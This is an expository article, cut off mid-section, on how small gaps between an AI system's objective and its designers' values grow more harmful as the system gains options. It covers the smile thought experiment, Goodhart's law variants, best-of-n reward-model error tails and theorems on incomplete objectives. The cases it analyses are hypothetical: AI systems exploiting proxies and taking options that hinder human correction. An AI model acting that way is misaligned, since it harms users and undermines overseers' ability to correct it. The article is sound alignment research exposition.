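# How small misalignments grow in consequence as AI systems gain more possible actions

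## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the part of AI research that deals with getting systems to pursue what their designers intend. Designers seldom manage to write down, or train into a system, exactly what they want, so they settle for something close. One of the field's central arguments is that something close can be good enough while a system has few possible actions, but can become harmful once it has many, even if its goals stay the same. A long record of good behaviour would then be weaker evidence than it looks, because the system had few options at the time.

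In steps, the reasoning runs:

1. Designers judge how good an outcome is by their values, V. The system they build ranks outcomes by something slightly different, its objective U.
2. At first the system chooses from a narrow set of options. The option that scores highest on U is also good by V, so the designers see what they hoped to see.
3. The set of options widens.
4. The system goes on choosing whatever scores highest on U. In the wider set, that is a new option.
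5. The new option is bad by V.

U is the same in step 5 as in step 1, and the only change is that it ranks a longer list. Nobody has tampered with the system, and no fault has developed.

### Terms

"Option" in those steps covers whole plans as well as single acts. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, and the *action space* is the set of actions and policies that a system can both think of and carry out. A program with full access to a bank's payment system therefore has a small action space if it can't work out how to move money, and so does an excellent planner that can only print text to a screen nobody reads.

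The *objective* is the measure the system actually uses to rank outcomes, whether programmers wrote it as code or training produced it as a disposition. It is also called a proxy when it is meant to stand in for V. The *optimum* is the option in the action space that ranks highest on the objective. For a real system, this means the best option it has worked out how to reach, which may be much worse than the best one in the space.

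Writers use "misalignment" in more than one way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, and Joe Carlsmith, who applies it to unintended behaviour that stems from a system's objectives. Only the first sense fits here. If misalignment meant behaviour, the system above would be aligned in step 2 and misaligned in step 5 even though nothing inside it had changed, and the definition would obscure how the same goals can have larger consequences when a system has more possible actions.

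### The system that makes people smile

The usual illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Context disaster*, a page on Arbital, a wiki that carries much of his alignment writing, programmers who want an AI to make people happy train it to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by doing its assigned tasks well. Then it gains control of a few simple robots and finds that it can make people smile by tickling them. The programmers patch this behavior. Later, when it understands people better, it finds that it can give them heroin. Eventually it fills the galaxies with the smallest things that its objective counts as happiness and that take the fewest resources to make. Yudkowsky deliberately made the example unrealistically simple.

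The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate a modest version of the story. A V of zero represents what the designers would have had if they had never run the system.

| Option | Available | U: smiles per day | V: value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions curtly | from the start | 10 | 1 |
| Tell jokes instead of answering | from the start | 25 | 2 |
| Answer questions with care | from the start | 40 | 6 |
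| Give users heroin | later | 300 | −80 |
| Stretch users' faces into smiles with robotic fingers | later | 900 | −90 |

With three options, the system answers questions with care, which is what its designers would have picked. U and V rank all three in the same order, so a tester who saw only the top three rows would have measured no misalignment. With five options, the system chooses the robotic fingers, and U and V disagree on the order of seven of the ten pairs.

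U and V agree at first because pleasing people is the only way to get a smile in the narrow set, so whatever raises U also raises V. Both later options produce smiles without achieving anything the designers cared about. This is also why patching helps less than it seems to. Forbidding tickling removes one way of getting such smiles, but the objective still rewards them, so a smarter system with the same objective is liable to find another way.

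Yudkowsky's name for the pattern is "more possibilities, more problems", and he gives it a formula. Let Π₁ be the narrow set of policies open to the AI at time t, and Π₂ the wider set open to it at a later time u. Let π₁ be the policy in Π₁ with the highest expected U, and π₂ the policy in Π₂ with the highest expected U. Write E[V | π] for the value of V that someone expects if the AI follows policy π. Then the pattern is:

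- E[V | π₁] > 0, by the programmers' beliefs at time t
- E[V | π₁] > 0, by the AI's own beliefs at time t
- E[V | π₂] < 0, by the AI's beliefs at time u

The pattern above includes the AI's own beliefs at time t to exclude cases of deception. If the AI already expected its early policy to turn out badly as judged by V, its good behaviour would be deceptive, which is a different problem. Here, the programmers and the AI both sincerely expect a good result from π₁.

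In this formula, zero is the value of never having run the AI, so "bad" means worse than that, which is a much stronger claim than "worse than it could have been". Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that many theoretical results about wrong objectives blur the two. Like Yudkowsky, they use the value people get if no one deploys the agent as a reference point, and they add a lower one, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. This second value is typically far lower because people have spent a long time arranging the world to their own benefit, and an agent with other aims can undo that. A system may therefore disappoint its designers, leave them worse off than if they had never built it, or destroy what they already had, and an argument that shows the first does not by itself show the last.

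### How small a difference can be

The smile story doesn't show that the difference between U and V was small, since smiles are a crude stand-in for happiness. Whether a misalignment counts as small depends on the measure, which might be the correlation between U and V, the share of outcomes that U scores wrongly, or the number of things U leaves out.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a railway example in which misalignment is measured by the share of outcomes scored wrongly. An AI controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. If both trains go straight, V is 0.9. If only one turns, it loses time, and V is 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which train it is. If both turn, they collide, and V is 0. The AI's objective, U, gives the correct scores to the three safe outcomes but gives the collision 1.0. U is therefore right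 about three of the four outcomes but ranks the worst one highest. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and an objective that was wrong about only one of them, a collision, could still rank it first.

Cross and colleagues also define *optimisation pressure* exactly. It is how strongly a system's choices concentrate on the options that score highest on U. They start from a probability distribution over outcomes and a parameter, k. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged. As k rises, the expected score on U never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on outcomes at or near the top of U. One rule that does this multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(k × U) and rescales so that the total is one.

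The following figures come from applying the rule to the junction with equal starting odds. If a mechanical lock makes the collision impossible, raising k from 0 to 10 increases the average V from 0.67 to 0.87, so harder optimisation helps. Without the lock, the same change in k lowers the average V from 0.50 to 0.26, and at k = 50 it is below 0.01. The objective is the same in both cases, so whether harder optimisation helps or hurts depends here on whether the collision is possible.

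The example shows that an objective this close to V can be disastrous, but not that training tends to produce such objectives. The junction went wrong only because the objective's one error overrated the collision. An error of the same size that underrated one of the slower routes would have done no harm.

### How the options widen

Step 3 can happen in several ways, and designers control some of them better than others.

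A policy is available to a system only if the system can find it, so better planning adds policies that were already physically possible. Two chess players face the same legal moves, but the stronger one can find lines of play that the weaker one cannot. Yudkowsky treats growing intelligence as the typical way a system gains options. It is also the hardest to see from outside, since no one has to grant the system anything.

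An AI system gains tools and permissions when somebody decides to grant them, and there is usually a record of the decision. For example, an assistant that could only draft emails might be allowed to send them, or a program that could only read a database might be allowed to change it. But the person who grants a permission seldom works through every plan it makes possible in combination with the permissions the system already has.

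Longer time horizons add plans whose benefits come late. A plan that takes three weeks is useless to a system that runs for ten minutes per task, but it becomes an option if the system can run for three weeks. Long plans are also harder to test, because testers can see the early steps go well without learning how the plan ends.

Less supervision also widens the set of possible actions, even when the system is no smarter and has no new tools. An action that a reviewer would block, or reverse within the hour, becomes a real option only when the reviewer is removed.

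The most natural objection, as summarised by the philosopher John Danaher, is that engineers can test an AI in a constrained environment and release it only if it behaves well. Yudkowsky responds by comparing testing to drawing from a barrel. Random draws support firm statistical conclusions about later draws from the same barrel, but not about draws from a different one. He concedes that they still provide some evidence about a different barrel if the two are alike. A test's usefulness therefore depends on how closely the AI's options during testing resemble its options at release, and a constrained environment deliberately gives it fewer options.

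### Where the idea came from

The smile example began as a criticism of a real proposal. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and making that happiness the innate goal of more intelligent machines. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), a mailing-list message, quotes Yudkowsky's objection, which already makes the argument about widening options: the goal will "appear to work" until the AI has the physical ability to replace people with tiny happy-looking mannequins.

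Hibbard's reply deserves more credit than it usually gets. He wrote that a truly intelligent system would learn a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, food, freedom and friends, and would act on that model, much as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a set of pictures labelled "smile" fits a concept that includes molecular smiley faces just as well as one that excludes them, and that even an AI with a perfect concept of a human smile could still produce human smiles by force. This refutes the idea that better recognition is enough, but it is a weaker objection to Hibbard's comparison with a baby. Whether learning enriches a system's aims as well as its knowledge depends on the training method, and a thought experiment cannot settle it. The *complexity of value* thesis gives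 Yudkowsky's side a general reason for doubt. Practice at finding the truth carries over to new problems because truth-finding has a common core. Doing good has no such simple core, so good conduct on familiar problems may not carry over to a very different one.

The best-known source, Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), is about the slightly different question of what a future would be worth if it were shaped by a mind with almost all of human values. Yudkowsky suggests that if the mind lacked only the dislike of repetition, it might replay one highly optimised experience until the end of time. The essay's claim about how bad the final optimum would be remains disputed, and it does not discuss a growing set of options.

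The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the two ideas to a wide readership. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. It answers questions, has a delightful personality and earns money, and it does all this better as it becomes more capable, until it is clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Bostrom summarises the general lesson: "When dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." If he is right, accurate measurements showing that each new model is safer than the last may still be a poor guide to the safety of the next one.

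### What the argument needs

The argument requires two conditions. First, U and V must differ, since a system that ranked outcomes exactly as its designers do would only gain from having more options. Second, the system must act on U with some consistency, because step 4 fails for a system that does not reliably choose the option that scores highest.

The second condition is the more doubtful one for present systems. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's errors into bias and variance. On a multiple-choice question, a model has high bias if it gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, and high variance if its answers scatter over the choices. Consistent pursuit of a wrong objective would show up as bias, while failures from variance look more like industrial accidents. In one of the paper's synthetic environments, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger,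 the reverse of what step 4 requires. This finding weakens the argument but does not refute it, because a system can do damage without being consistent all the time, for example by choosing an irreversible action once.

The kind of objective also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) separates objectives that score outcomes from those that score the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate people. A system trained to imitate gets no credit for finding a new way to reach an outcome. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but the reward then covers every way of reaching the cure, including those the designer would have ruled out.

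If both conditions hold, four mechanisms can turn a wider action space into a worse result. The first is selection. The more options U ranks, the more likely it is that the top option is one U overrates. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people or machines select on it. The second is neglect, where U leaves out something that V includes, so each new option is a possible way of sacrificing it for a higher score. Third, some new options interfere with correction, which is people's ability to notice an error and then stop, retrain or replace the system. Fourth, wider reach makes each mistake more harmful. Misreading a figure in a draft report wastes a few minutes, but the same mistake by a system that controls a power grid can black out a city. This last mechanism doesn't require a consistent objective, because an erratic system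 with the same controls can cause the same harm by accident.

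## How choosing from more options selects for errors

Suppose U is V plus an error, and the system picks the option with the highest U out of n options. An option can have the highest U because its V is high or because its error is large. As n grows, the highest V among the options rises, but so does the largest error. Whether more options help depends on which of the two rises faster.

This simple model closely matches *best-of-n sampling*, a common practice in which a language model writes n answers to one question and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The scores come from a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. U is the reward model's score. The language model and the reward model both stay the same as n rises, so if the answers get worse, selection alone is the cause.

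### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the alternative with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even when their estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, three alternatives are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen alternative falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 such alternatives, the expected shortfall is about 2.0.

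The shortfall is smaller when the alternatives differ in true value, because the highest estimate then often belongs to the best one. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For true values one standard deviation apart, their original paper put the expected shortfall at 0.22. Their correction (Smith and Winkler 2007) fixed a fault in the simulation and raised the figure to 0.54. The shortfall is this large even though the method picks the best alternative 73% of the time.

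Yudkowsky applies the idea to AI on Arbital under the name "Goodhart's Curse", and argues that the curse gets worse as the option space widens. Strictly, this means that the gap between U and V grows, which can happen even while V rises. A buyer who expects a house worth 100 and gets one worth 90 is disappointed, but still does better than a buyer who expects 50 and gets 50.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with prior knowledge and so pull extreme estimates towards more ordinary values. This removes the disappointment but doesn't always improve the choice. If the alternatives looked alike beforehand and the estimates are equally noisy, with normal errors, the adjustment moves them all towards the same value by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change. The decision-maker picks the same alternative but expects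 less of it. The adjustment can change the choice only if it uses some information about which options, or which scores, are likely to have large errors.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the statistical link between a proxy and a goal.

The optimizer's curse arises from *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for a high U also selects for a high error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. In their model it is mild, because selection still raises V, though by less than it raises U.

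*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the options with extreme scores differ in kind from the ordinary ones on which people saw U and V agree. The measure may be too crude. Suppose that x kilograms of fertiliser add V = x − x²/1,000 to the value of a field's crop, and that the farm's records stop at 50 kilograms. A program that scores plans by U = x overstates V by at most 2.5 within the records and ranks every plan there correctly. Its ranking stays correct up to 500 kilograms, after which more fertiliser lowers V. At 1,000 kilograms the fertiliser adds nothing, and at 2,000 it reduces the crop's value by 2,000. This example contains no noise. Alternatively, the world may work differently beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design limit.

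*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A Bayesian adjustment can deal with regressional Goodhart because ordinary data show how large ordinary errors are. But a farmer whose rough records stop at 50 has little evidence about what happens at 2,000 kilograms.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure directly. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure, but nobody learns more. The robotic fingers in the smile example similarly produce a smile without the happiness that usually causes it. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with different goals. In the standard story, which may be a legend, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. Both variants can add options with a high U and a low V to the list, so they involve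 more than noise in a fixed list of options.

### Three errors with the same correlation

How much damage can a small error do? Suppose that V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that an average option is worth 0 and roughly one in 740 is worth more than 3. Now compare three kinds of error:

- Normal error: every option gets its own small error from a normal distribution with variance 0.01.
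- Rare error: one option in 10,000, at random, gets an error of 10, and the rest get none.
- Rare error on the worst options: one option in 10,000 again gets an error of 10, but these are the options with the lowest V.

In all three cases, U and V correlate at 0.995 and the variance of the error is about 0.01. A tester who checked 500 random options would have a 95% chance of seeing no rare error. The table gives the average V of the option with the highest U.

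| Options (n) | Normal error | Rare error | Rare error on the worst options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 1.6 | −1.1 |
| 30,000 | 4.1 | 0.9 | −3.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 1.5 | −3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 | −3.7 |

With the normal error, V keeps rising as options are added. The expected maximum of n standard normal draws stays just below √(2 ln n), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n sampling. The maximum grows slowly but without limit. Because V and the error are both normal, on average 99% of a high score comes from V and 1% from the error, however high the score. At a million options, the error contributes about 0.05 to the winner's score.

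With the rare error, the chosen option's average V rises as options are added, then falls, then rises again. Up to about 1,000 options, the pool probably contains no option with the error, and the system then picks as well as if U were perfect. With 10,000 options, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the error. Such an option almost always wins, because the error adds 10 to its U, while the best of the other options has a U of only about 3.9. But the error falls on options at random, so if only one has it, that option's V averages 0. Across all pools, the average V of the chosen option drops to 1.6. The fall ends near 30,000 options, at about 0.9. By then 95% of pools contain the error, but typically on only about three options, so the system is usually choosing the best of about three random options.

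V then recovers because the pool comes to include many options with the error. They all have the same error, so U ranks them correctly against each other. A million options include about 100 of them, and the system picks the best of those, which has a V of 2.5. With a perfect objective, it would have needed only 100 options to reach that value. With U, it would need more than three million to match what it achieved with 1,000.

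Here the expected V of the selected option never falls below the pool's average, and this holds for any error that is independent of V. If two options' errors come from the same distribution, the option with the higher V is at least as likely to end up with the highest U. On average, selection therefore favours better options or makes no difference.

That requires the error to occur in bad options, as it does in the last column. Once an option with the error turns up, the system takes one of the worst options in the pool. More options don't help after that, because even the best option in the worst ten-thousandth is worth only −3.7. Heroin in the smile example has this structure, since the same effect on the brain produces the smiles and ruins the user. So does the railway junction in the paper by Cross and colleagues, where the only option U overrated was the collision.

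The average option in a wide action space may be terrible, so "no worse than average" is less reassuring than it sounds. Random commands to a bank's payment system would leave the bank worse off than if it had never installed the program. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar argument for value fragility, in which the correlation between U and V breaks down under extreme optimisation and the result is worth no more than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing. He adds that the argument still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

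### Light and heavy tails

The normal error and the rare error have the same variance but differ in the *tail*, the part of the distribution far from its centre. The normal error has a light tail, which thins out so fast that an error ten times the standard deviation is unlikely enough to ignore. A heavy tail fades more slowly than any exponential curve. If the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³, for example, doubling x makes such an error only eight times rarer.

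*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about a system that picks a random option from those with U above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. Both assume that the error is independent of V. If the error is heavy-tailed and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average V of the chosen option returns to the average of the pool, because a very large U almost always comes from an extreme error. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper bound, the average V rises without limit, because extreme errors are so rare that V must supply much of a very large U. The paper calls the first result a "catastrophe", though it means only that the system does no better on average than if it had picked at random from the whole pool.

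V recovers because the rare error in the table is bounded, so it isn't heavy-tailed in this sense. If errors followed a power law, there would always be a larger one to find, and the system would keep choosing options by the size of their errors.

Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to raise a reward model's score. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, measured by KL divergence, in the hope of limiting errors. With heavy-tailed rewards, this fails in principle, because a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. Such a policy behaves like the original model nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. If V is light-tailed, a policy this close to the original model gains almost nothing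 in V. With light tails and independence, by contrast, relaxing the penalty lets V grow without limit. The proof that bad policies exist doesn't show that training would find them, and Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training unfolds.

The researchers also scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with two reward models, and 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model with one of the two, Starling 7B. The rewards looked roughly normal except for Starling's on the random strings, where the evidence was ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high rewards found none high enough to matter. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward, and its KL divergence would have been very high. This is decent evidence of light tails in two small models from several years ago. It is indirect because the researchers could observe U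 but not the error, and their search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied the same question in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, using the correlation between U and V among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation goes to zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong when it turns negative, which makes further selection harmful. When V and the error are both normal, the law is very weak because the correlation fades extremely slowly. When V is bounded and the error is exponential, V reaches a plateau. If V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the overall correlation is 0.995, the plateau is about 0.97, so little is lost. With a power-law error, V rises and then falls sharply to the average of the pool, however close to 1 the correlation was at the start. Further selection is harmful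 here only compared with stopping earlier, since an independent error can't push V below average.

By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors, safely keeping only the top 1% of options requires a correlation of about 0.99995. With the normal error in the table, a correlation of 0.995 was good enough to pick one option in a million. So one can infer very little from the correlation alone about how hard it is safe to select. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found that if V has a thicker power-law tail than the error, U becomes an excellent guide to V among the highest-scoring options. That may be good news for searches in which a few options are enormously better than the rest, as is plausibly true of research ideas.

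The most recent of these results, from *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), concern best-of-n sampling directly and assume a bounded V and an independent error. As n grows, the V of the chosen option approaches its maximum if the error is normal, levels off somewhere above average if the error is Laplace (which has an exponential tail), and returns to the average if the error is heavy-tailed.

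They start from an exact formula. Let Q(q) be the average V of the options at quantile q of U, so that Q(0.99) is the average V of options that outscore 99% of the pool. Then the expected V of the best of n is

∫₀¹ Q(q) · n · q^(n−1) dq.

The weight n · q^(n−1) concentrates near q = 1 as n grows. At n = 64, about half of it lies on the top 1% of scores. V can fall as n rises only if Q decreases somewhere, so that some higher scores go with lower V.

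The formula also shows how long a defect can stay hidden. Suppose U is sound except in the top fraction δ of its range. Gui and colleagues prove that the defect changes the result by at most n × δ times the full range of V, so it hardly matters until n approaches 1/δ. The rare error in the table affects about one option in 10,000, all at the top of the range, and has almost no effect at n = 100. A curve that rises in a test with few options may therefore fall with more. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the error followed a t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks almost normal but has heavy tails. In theory, V must eventually return to average, but it was still rising at n = 512, where the simulation stopped. In pools of real answers, they found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

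*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also shows how little a reward model's average error can matter. It derives an upper bound on regret, the gap between the V that a selection rule achieves and the best V achievable. For best-of-n sampling, this bound grows with the reward model's largest error on any answer.

### When the error depends on V

The reassuring theorems all assume that the error is independent of V. Kwa and colleagues write that real reward models seem to violate this assumption, and that the obvious ways to weaken it make the theorems false. Their counterexample uses a normal V and an error that averages zero at every level of V. Options with V between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all others get no error. Although the tails are light, the average V of the selected options no longer grows without limit as selection gets stronger, because almost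 all the options with very high scores are mediocre. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because options with V near 1 need slightly less error to reach any given score.

If the error varies most where V is lowest, choosing from more options eventually lowers V. Gui and colleagues prove that when the error is normal but its spread depends on V, the chosen option's V approaches the level where the spread is greatest as n grows. If that level is below average, picking the top scorer ends up worse than picking at random. In their simulations, this happened by n = 512, including in one set-up where U still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

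Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out roughly when the turn comes for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers are normal with a lower mean μ₂ but a larger standard deviation σ₂. Right answers tend to win while n is small, because their mean is higher. The best wrong answer catches up at around

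n* = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) ),

and as n goes on rising, the chance of choosing a right answer goes to zero. If the means are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3,000. Narrow the second standard deviation to 1.125 and n* jumps to about 80 trillion.

Because of that sensitivity, a limit theorem may describe a disaster that would appear only after more samples than anyone will ever draw. But n counts random draws, and a capable planner can deliberately build a plan that random sampling would produce once in 80 trillion tries. New tools and permissions also add new kinds of options, whose errors may be very different from the old ones, so the number of options is only a rough measure of the size of an action space.

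An error that depends on V can make the outcome arbitrarily bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of V, but its tail gets thicker as V decreases. As selection tightens, the expected V of the selected options goes to minus infinity. Checking the mean and variance of the error separately for good and bad options would not reveal the problem.

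*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that V and the error are independent in two specific cases. In the first, V and the error are jointly normal and V has the larger variance. Stronger selection then raises V without limit, even though the correlation between V and U among the top scorers fades to zero. This result is narrow because it relies on joint normality, which makes average V follow the same straight line at every level of U. In the second case, V is exponential, the error follows a power law, and large errors go with low V. Selection then drives V to zero, the lowest value it can take. V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what one would expect from the theorems that assume independence.

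Experiments have found that optimising against a reward model can lower true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence is the likely reason, since the reward models they measured had light tails, but they allow that other reward models may have heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how quickly users get hooked on what they see. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The candidate that ranked highest on this measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539. An objective that leaves out something people value can create the same kind of dependence, because giving up that thing often makes a higher U possible.

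## When the objective leaves out or misjudges a little

If the things people value compete for the same resources, a system can raise its score by taking them from whatever its objective leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this and proves under what conditions the resulting loss has no limit.

### Attributes, resources and floors

In the model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. V rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. U works the same way but depends on only some of the attributes. The results below hold even if U leaves out only one.

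A resource constraint rules out states in which every attribute is high at once, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. Within these limits, the system changes the world step by step until U is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the route it takes, so the results don't depend on a particular optimisation method.

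Their first theorem is that if the system settles in some state, every attribute missing from U is at its floor in that state. If one of them were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that U includes. That would raise U, so the system could not have settled. This holds however much the missing attribute matters to people, so a system that maximises U will give up any amount of it for even the smallest gain in U.

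Reducing something to its minimum isn't necessarily bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. A company does this when it stops spending on something nobody wants much.

The paper's main example is an algorithm that recommends content. The four attributes are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and V is their sum. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Ad revenue is easy to measure but well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers build U from ad revenue and engagement quality alone.

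Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), no attribute can fall below zero, and the system raises the first two attributes equally while lowering the other two equally.

| Stage | Revenue and quality | Diversity and well-being | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Near the end | 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.14 | 14.14 |

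V rises from 16 to 20, the best possible value, and then falls below where it started. U rises throughout, so the designers can't tell from U when to stop. The tradeoff is worst in the last stretch, where U gains 0.14 and V loses 1.86. Even so, the users end up only modestly worse off, with V at 14.1 instead of 16, because diversity and well-being can't go below zero.

### Lower floors, larger losses

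The second theorem shows that, for any level of V, however bad, optimising U must eventually push V down to that level or below if a certain condition holds and the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

The condition is that, for every level of V, the set of feasible states worth at least that much is *compact*. Roughly, this means the set is bounded, so changing the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than that level. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. If each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it takes, extreme trades stop being worthwhile.

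The proof resembles the first one. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest U among the feasible states worth at least the chosen level. Starting from that state, the system can lower an omitted attribute a little further, if the floor allows, and use the resources for something in U. The new state has a higher U than any feasible state worth at least the chosen level, so a system that keeps raising U must leave those states permanently. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. Without compactness, there is some incomplete objective that a system can pursue to the limit while V keeps returning to an acceptable level.

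The recommendation example can't illustrate unlimited loss, because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources. A smaller example from the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), works better. It has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, with V = x + y, U = x, and the resource constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best possible V is about 6.6. Neth sets both floors at zero, and the other rows below lower the floor of y.

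| Floor of y | Final U | Final V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Removing the floor altogether would raise U by less than 0.08 and would let V fall without limit.

Now suppose the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, worth 4. With the floor at zero, optimising U leaves people slightly better off, at 4.25. With the floor at −1, it leaves them worse off, at 3.29. The objective, starting point and resources are the same in both cases. The only difference is that the system can lower y a little further in the second.

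In this model, a wider action space does harm by lowering the floors on how bad outcomes can get. A recommendation algorithm that can only reorder existing posts can do limited harm to a community. If its developers let it write posts and send messages to users, it can do more harm, even with the same U. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) allows for a similar delay in its scenarios of AI takeover, where human extinction may come only after a misaligned AI gains a new capability.

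But new abilities can also relax the resource constraint. If better technology raised the limit in the recommendation example from 100 to 400, with floors still at zero, the same incomplete objective would bring V to 28.3. That is below the new best of 40 but far above the original 16. In this model, whether a gain in capability makes an incomplete objective more harmful depends partly on whether the gain mostly adds resources or mostly makes it possible to run down things the objective ignores.

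### Neth's objections

Neth gives two reasons for thinking that compactness is the wrong condition. The first is that it is too weak to show that harm will happen, because that depends on where the lower bounds are. In the example that starts at (2, 2), compactness holds, but optimising U still helps because of the lower bound.

The compactness condition is also too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than zero, then every state within the resource limit is worth at least zero, and the set of those states is unbounded because the condition ignores the floors. An incomplete objective can still do harm in such a world. Neth shows this by using an S-shaped curve to squeeze V = x + y into the range from 0 to 1. The order of the states doesn't change, so optimising x leads to the same poor corner as before, but compactness no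 longer holds.

Neth's replacement is a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this directly implies that a system that fully optimises U will make things worse. Neth's condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it replaces an abstract property with a question that people can try to answer about a real case, which is whether any amount of what the objective rewards would make up for losing the attribute completely.

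Whether Actual Balance holds also depends on the floor. In the example that starts at (2, 2), it fails when the floor of y is 0 and holds when the floor is −1. Harm can also occur without Actual Balance. In the recommendation example, a state with no diversity but plenty of everything else could be worth 17.3, which is better than the starting 16, and the same is true of well-being. Neither attribute is indispensable alone, but the system drives both to zero, which lowers V to 14.1.

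The theorems have two further limits, whichever condition is used. They describe where the system ends up but not how fast it gets there, so they're compatible with a long period of improvement. They also cover only a narrow class of objectives, those that leave out some attributes, which Neth calls subset proxies. Other objectives might include every attribute but weigh them wrongly, or measure something else that merely correlates with V. Neth extends the first theorem to some of the correlated objectives, since its proof requires U, but not V, to rise with the attributes that U measures. Wrongly weighted objectives need a different treatment.

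### Every attribute, wrong exchange rates

Cross and colleagues supply one in their paper, the source of the railway junction in the first section. The paper covers several kinds of near-copy of V, and all of its results use the same two definitions.

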